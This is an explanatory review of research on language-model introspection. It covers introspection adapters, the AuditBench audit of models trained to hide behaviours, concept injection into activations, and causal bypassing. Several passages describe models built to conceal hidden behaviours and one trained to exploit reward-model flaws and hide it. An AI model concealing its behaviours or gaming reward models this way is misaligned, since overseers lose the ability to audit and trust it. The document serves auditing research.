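In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues tried to turn this unreliable ability into an auditing tool. They began with many fine-tuned versions of the same model, in most cases Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks or mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained a single additional LoRA adapter, the introspection adapter, to make each version describe its own behaviour.

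At each training step, the researchers load a fine-tuned model and ask it a general question, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics. They adjust only the introspection adapter, to make the correct description more probable. Since the questions don't mention the behaviour, the adapter has to make the answer depend on what is different about each model. In a second stage, an AI judge grades the reports for accuracy, and the researchers train the adapter to prefer the more accurate ones.

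The researchers tested the introspection adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as promoting a country's interests, and not to disclose them when asked. An AI investigator questions each model, makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. The investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best method, and 44% with the best method that examined the model's internals.

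A harder case was a model that others had trained to exploit the flaws of a reward model, a system that scores a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had 52 known behaviours that served this aim. Across 100 questions, it reported 16 of them with the adapter and two without. It had generalised to one of the 16 without learning it directly. It never reported that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model, perhaps partly because the adapter had learned to report only one behaviour per model. An auditor would still have had to work out that aim from the reported behaviours.

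The method worked better on larger models. In the Qwen3 family, the rate of correct reports on new behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size, so model size alone does not explain the gain. Training on a wider range of behaviours also helped with familiar kinds of behaviour. On AuditBench, however, the rate at 14 billion parameters rose from 1.9% with one category of training behaviour to 10.0% with five, and then stopped improving.

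A serious weakness is that the adapter often makes a model report a behaviour from the adapter's training when the model has none of those behaviours. The problem is especially bad with the original model, before any behaviour has been added. An auditor therefore can't take such a report as proof that a model has the behaviour.

### An adapter for each model

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (July 2026), Kutsyk and Zieliński tested a released introspection adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. The results were uneven. The adapter succeeded on all 100 questions for a model that inserted French phrases into its replies when the prompt contained some French. It succeeded on none for a model that switched entirely to French after a trigger, and nearly every answer described a different behaviour.

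They instead train a separate adapter for each model, using that model's fine-tuning data. They average the difference between the model's activations on this data and on ordinary prompts, and treat the result as the direction of the learned behaviour. They then train the adapter to keep the activations close to this direction while the model answers general questions about itself. They also train the adapter to keep the answers in coherent English, because a model pushed towards French may otherwise reply in French instead of mentioning it.

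Kutsyk and Zieliński sampled five answers to each question and counted a success if any of them described the behaviour. Their adapters succeeded on 66% of questions on average, against 39% for the introspection adapter. They claimed a wrong behaviour in 29% of all answers, against 59% for the introspection adapter. These figures come from an AI judge. When independent raters checked a sample, the introspection adapter's rate of false claims was 1.3 to 1.7 times that of the new adapters, rather than about twice.

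The researchers also checked whether the reports merely repeated the training data. They saved the French-switching model at five points during its fine-tuning and trained a reporting adapter for each. The adapter succeeded on at most 8% of questions when the model had barely learned to switch languages, and on more than 50% once the model had mostly learned to do so. The reports therefore depended on what the model had learned, not only on the data. But the researchers had found the relevant direction themselves and trained the adapter to strengthen it, so the experiment shows that a model can describe such a direction, but not whether it could find one unaided.

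### Whether the training reveals self-knowledge or creates it

Shenoy and colleagues think that introspection adapters bring out an ability that models already have, because even very small adapters work. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter on one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, and a single fixed vector more than doubled the rate of correct reports. They conclude that the relevant information must already be accessible inside the model.

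The size of the adapter is weak evidence for this. A single vector can also make a model seek risks it previously avoided, so a small change can produce a new behaviour as well as bring out an old one. Singh and colleagues raise a similar concern about fine-tuning models to detect interference with their activations, since the training may give the models a mechanism for that one task rather than reveal a general capacity.

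A better test used behaviours that the adapter had never learned to report. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench models whose answers had never revealed their hidden behaviours, and fine-tuned a set of new versions from each. They trained an introspection adapter to report only the behaviours added to these versions, then applied it to the original model. With the adapter, the two models described their hidden behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers. An adapter that had only learned to pick out recent changes should have missed these behaviours, because they were present throughout its training. The rates are low, though, and the researchers compare them only with the rates for the same models without an adapter. A stricter comparison would measure how often the adapter produces the same descriptions when applied to models that lack the behaviours.

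The training most plausibly creates much of the ability to report, but not the information reported. Models with different hidden behaviours give different correct answers to the same question, so the information must already be in their weights. But a probe can also learn to read information from a model's activations, and nobody would call that the model's self-knowledge. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapters produce introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense. Researchers could test for such introspection by training a second model on the same labelled examples, giving it the first model's activations, and checking whether it describes the hidden behaviours less accurately than the first model does.

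## Models asked to notice changes to their activations, from October 2025

After fine-tuning a model, researchers know what they trained it on but have to infer what it learned. In October 2025 Anthropic published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, in which Jack Lindsey avoided much of this uncertainty by creating the internal state himself. He added the steering vector for a concept to a model's activations, a method he called concept injection, and then asked the model whether it noticed anything.

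### How concept injection works

Lindsey made vectors for 50 randomly chosen words. He recorded the model's activations just before it replied to a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words.

In the main experiment, Lindsey used the prompt to tell the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and that some trials would be controls with no injection, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector at one layer from just before this question until the end of the reply.

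Another model graded the replies. A reply succeeded only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has just written an out-of-place word can infer from its own text that something is wrong. In one reply, the model denied any injection, mentioned "my typical amphitheaters", and then changed its answer.

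Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected concepts at the best strength, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Anthropic's released models never falsely claimed to detect an injection in 100 control trials, though the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Weak injections often went unnoticed, while strong ones made the model ramble about the concept. Sometimes the concept affected the reply even when the model denied detecting it. After an injection of "ocean", one model said that it detected nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

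A "bread" vector makes a model talk about bread anyway, so it is harder to explain why the model first says "yes" than why it then names the concept. To test whether the vectors simply made "yes" more likely, Lindsey asked unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. The model might also claim an injection because that makes it natural to mention bread next, so he told it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials.

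### Lindsey's criteria

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state (grounding). The state must affect the description through the model's internal processing, not through text the model has already written (internality). Finally, the description must come from a second-order representation, meaning a representation of the state itself, and not just from a tendency to say a word such as "bread".

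Concept injection tests accuracy, grounding and internality fairly directly. Lindsey says he does not directly demonstrate a second-order representation. He argues indirectly that the model must have registered something unusual about its state before answering "yes", because it can't turn the impulse to say "bread" straight into that answer.

In another experiment, he inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and, without mentioning injection, asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called the word an accident. If he had injected the "bread" vector while the model read the preceding text, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the vector after the word had no such effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether a word was its own,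 though here they led it to a false answer. Injection worked best at an earlier layer than in the main experiment, which suggests that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms.

### Replications on open models

Outside researchers can't alter the activations of Anthropic's models, so they have repeated the experiment on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B detected injections at moderate rates, with no false positives under several versions of the prompt. Singh and colleagues reproduced the basic effect on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, but Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection.

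The prompt may explain that failure. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, also found weak detection in Qwen2.5-72B under a similar prompt, with 55% accuracy where guessing would give 50%. Adding any of several background documents to the prompt raised accuracy to between 79% and 94%.

A positive result can also be misleading. Macar and colleagues describe an experiment by Victor Godet on Mistral-22B, in which injections raised the probability of "yes" about as much for questions such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the introspection question. Godet later found that the model could still detect injections better than chance on a task without yes-or-no answers. Lindsey's control for a general bias towards "yes" therefore has to be repeated for each new model.

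Lederman and Mahowald found that models could detect an injection without identifying its content, and that they often made up a concept. Lindsey's results contain hints of this. When he injected random vectors at high strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injection on 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named had no discernible pattern. A version of Opus 4 trained not to refuse requests sometimes falsely reported injections on control trials, and its most common guesses were "apple" and "elephant".

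### A signal that the model denies

A model can also detect more than it reports in its written answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking about the injection, so the model could detect it only from activations stored while reading the earlier text. The researchers measured the probability that the next word would be "yes" instead of sampling answers.

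When the model was given a plain description of the experiment, that probability was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document explaining how information from earlier activations can reach later ones, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. If the added text had only made the model more willing to say "yes", both figures should have risen substantially.

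The researchers also applied the model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to its earlier layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply before the output. Training that discourages models from claiming unusual abilities might cause this drop, but the researchers did not test this.

They then asked the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. They scored its choices by mutual information, which ranges from zero if the choices are unrelated to the injected concept to about 3.17 bits if they identify it perfectly. The score rose from 0.61 bits to 1.05 with the explanatory document, and reached 1.66 with the best prompt. With that prompt, the model identified "programming" almost every time, but never "cats" or "bread". The model therefore had some information about which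 concept was injected, but Lederman and Mahowald object that such a result shows only that the injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

The prompt's effects were hard to predict. The same document cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Qwen did about as well when the researchers falsely told it they had fine-tuned its weights as when they correctly described an injection. Asking whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked even better, but a model could answer that question just from the concept's effect on its processing, without noticing any interference.

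### A mechanism that arises in post-training

Macar and colleagues looked inside Gemma 3 27B for what makes it answer "yes". They used a tool that breaks a layer's computation into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text or situation. Some features in the later layers, which the researchers call gates, push the model to answer "no" by default. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, and these features, called evidence carriers, suppress the gates so that the model can answer "yes".

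To test this, they injected a concept but held the main gates at their normal level, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to their suppressed level without injecting anything, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore cause much, but not all, of the effect. Naming the concept depends largely on other mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that a model can detect an injection without identifying the concept.

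The researchers also tested whether the model detects some concepts only because they point along a single direction that favours "yes". They took pairs of concepts that the model detected well, A and B, and injected A − B and B − A separately. These vectors are opposites, so if only one direction mattered, at most one of them could trigger detection. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs.

The ability appears during post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Gemma's base model reported an injection on 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials, so its answers did not indicate whether an injection had occurred. Macar and colleagues followed another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, through its training stages. Its answers first distinguished the two kinds of trial after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better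 of two answers. Training on the better answers alone did not have this effect, and the researchers do not know why the comparison matters.

Post-training may also hide some of the ability. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that underlies refusals, detection at a fairly low injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. In a separate experiment, training a single fixed vector to improve the model's answers raised detection of new concepts by 74.7 (apparently percentage points) without adding false positives.

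### Noticing that something is unusual

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection tests privileged access, because the text alone does not reveal the injection. They contrast it with experiments in which models learn from examples in the prompt to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input text did as well as the models on these tasks, so a model could succeed at them without introspecting.

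In May 2026 they argued that introspection in a strong sense also requires a second-order representation, one that represents the model's own internal state. Every answer a model gives depends on its activations, including its judgement of whether a film review is positive, which nobody calls introspection. They imagined a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would be accurate and depend on the internal state, but it would not represent anything about that state.

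In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where its activations were altered, so the model could answer correctly by detecting only that its state is unusual. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. When the only answers allowed were an injection or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in this condition too.

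That mistake is understandable, since neither option described what had happened. A more informative test added a third option, that the prompt had been manipulated. Llama then performed near chance and leaned towards reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed. A model that could distinguish altered activations from altered text should have done better, especially since the obsessive instruction was visible in the prompt.

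These results undermine the claim that the models recognise interference with their activations as interference. They do not settle whether the models have second-order representations. As Singh and colleagues point out, a model could represent its own state without identifying where that state came from, or learn to recognise the signature of an injection without representing its state at all. They conclude that the evidence is insufficient, not that the models can't introspect. They could not test the Claude models on which Lindsey based his claim.

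Macar and colleagues present evidence against the more deflationary explanations, which are that models have a general bias towards "yes" or that they claim an injection as a pretext for discussing the concept. They argue that the reports depend on the model's internal state in a "nontrivial way". But they describe the process as anomaly detection, which Singh and colleagues also consider a plausible explanation. It is still unclear whether detecting an anomaly in one's own activations amounts to representing them. Finding the circuit of carriers and gates doesn't settle this, since the imagined rule about the size of activations also detects anomalies.

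Lindsey himself had suggested anomaly detection as a possible mechanism. He warned that the models usually failed, that the mechanisms might be shallow and specialised, and that models never encounter injections in ordinary use. He had also used only a few prompts. Even when a model succeeded, he could verify only that it had detected an injection and identified the concept. The rest, such as Opus 4.1's descriptions of how an injected thought felt, may have been embellishment.

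### How easily an injection can be found

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues show that a model may need little to notice an injection. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked it which one. Guessing gives 11.1% accuracy. Ely Hahami and colleagues had introduced this kind of task because the answer is a number, so a bias towards "yes" can't raise the model's score.

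The researchers also trained a probe to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations just before it answered. The table shows results for injections at the first layer that were four times as large as the typical activations there.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The location was easy to read from the activations long before the model could report it. It was partly readable even in untrained networks with random weights. With stronger injections, a probe reading the activations just after the list found the right sentence 31.5% of the time, compared with 11.5% when nothing was injected. Attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, spreads traces of an injection even in an untrained model.

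This makes success at locating an injection weaker evidence of a general ability to inspect internal states, because the model only has to learn to use a conspicuous trace. The comparison is somewhat uneven, however, since the probe learned from 288 labelled trials and the model had no examples. Moving the injection to layer 6 also reduced the model's success rate to 37.7%.

The base model's 89.6% doesn't necessarily contradict Macar and colleagues' finding that detection appears only in post-training, because the tasks differ. Their base model failed because it claimed injections that had not happened, and a model that has to choose a sentence can't make that mistake. Post-training may therefore be needed for a model to decide when to report an injection, even if the base model can already locate one.

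### Causal bypassing

An accurate report can respond to an intervention without depending on the state that the intervention was meant to create. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett called this causal bypassing in November 2025. In a sound test, the intervention changes an internal state and that state causes the report:

intervention → state → report

In a bypass, the intervention also affects the report directly:

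intervention → report

The lottery experiments described earlier may involve such a bypass, because the training may have made the word "risk" more likely in any answer. Naming an injected concept may also involve one. Morris and Plunkett consider the "yes" in Lindsey's experiment the strongest existing evidence against bypassing, since a vector for bread is not directly connected to the idea of an injection.

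In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (October 2026) looked for bypassing without injecting anything. They used Qwen3-32B to repeat Plunkett and colleagues' experiment on fictional characters' preferences. The model learned to follow the preferences the researchers had set before it could report accurately on its choices. At step 1,000 of training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with those preferences, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report.

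They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, with one adapter in each pair built on each of these two versions of the model. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character's preferences from the same data, and both chose well, but only the one built on the later version reported accurately. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports, and compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones.

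They checked these estimates by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measuring the effect on the other. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is better evidence against bypassing than accuracy alone, because it suggests that the choices and the reports have a common cause. The method also offers a way to assess self-reports without checking, or even understanding, their content.

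The scores of the two groups overlap, so an auditor can't yet use the method to determine whether a particular model's reports are trustworthy. All the accurate adapters are built on one later version of the model and all the inaccurate ones on one earlier version, so other differences between those versions may explain part of the result. The common cause could also be a stored fact about the character, as in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, rather than a second-order representation.
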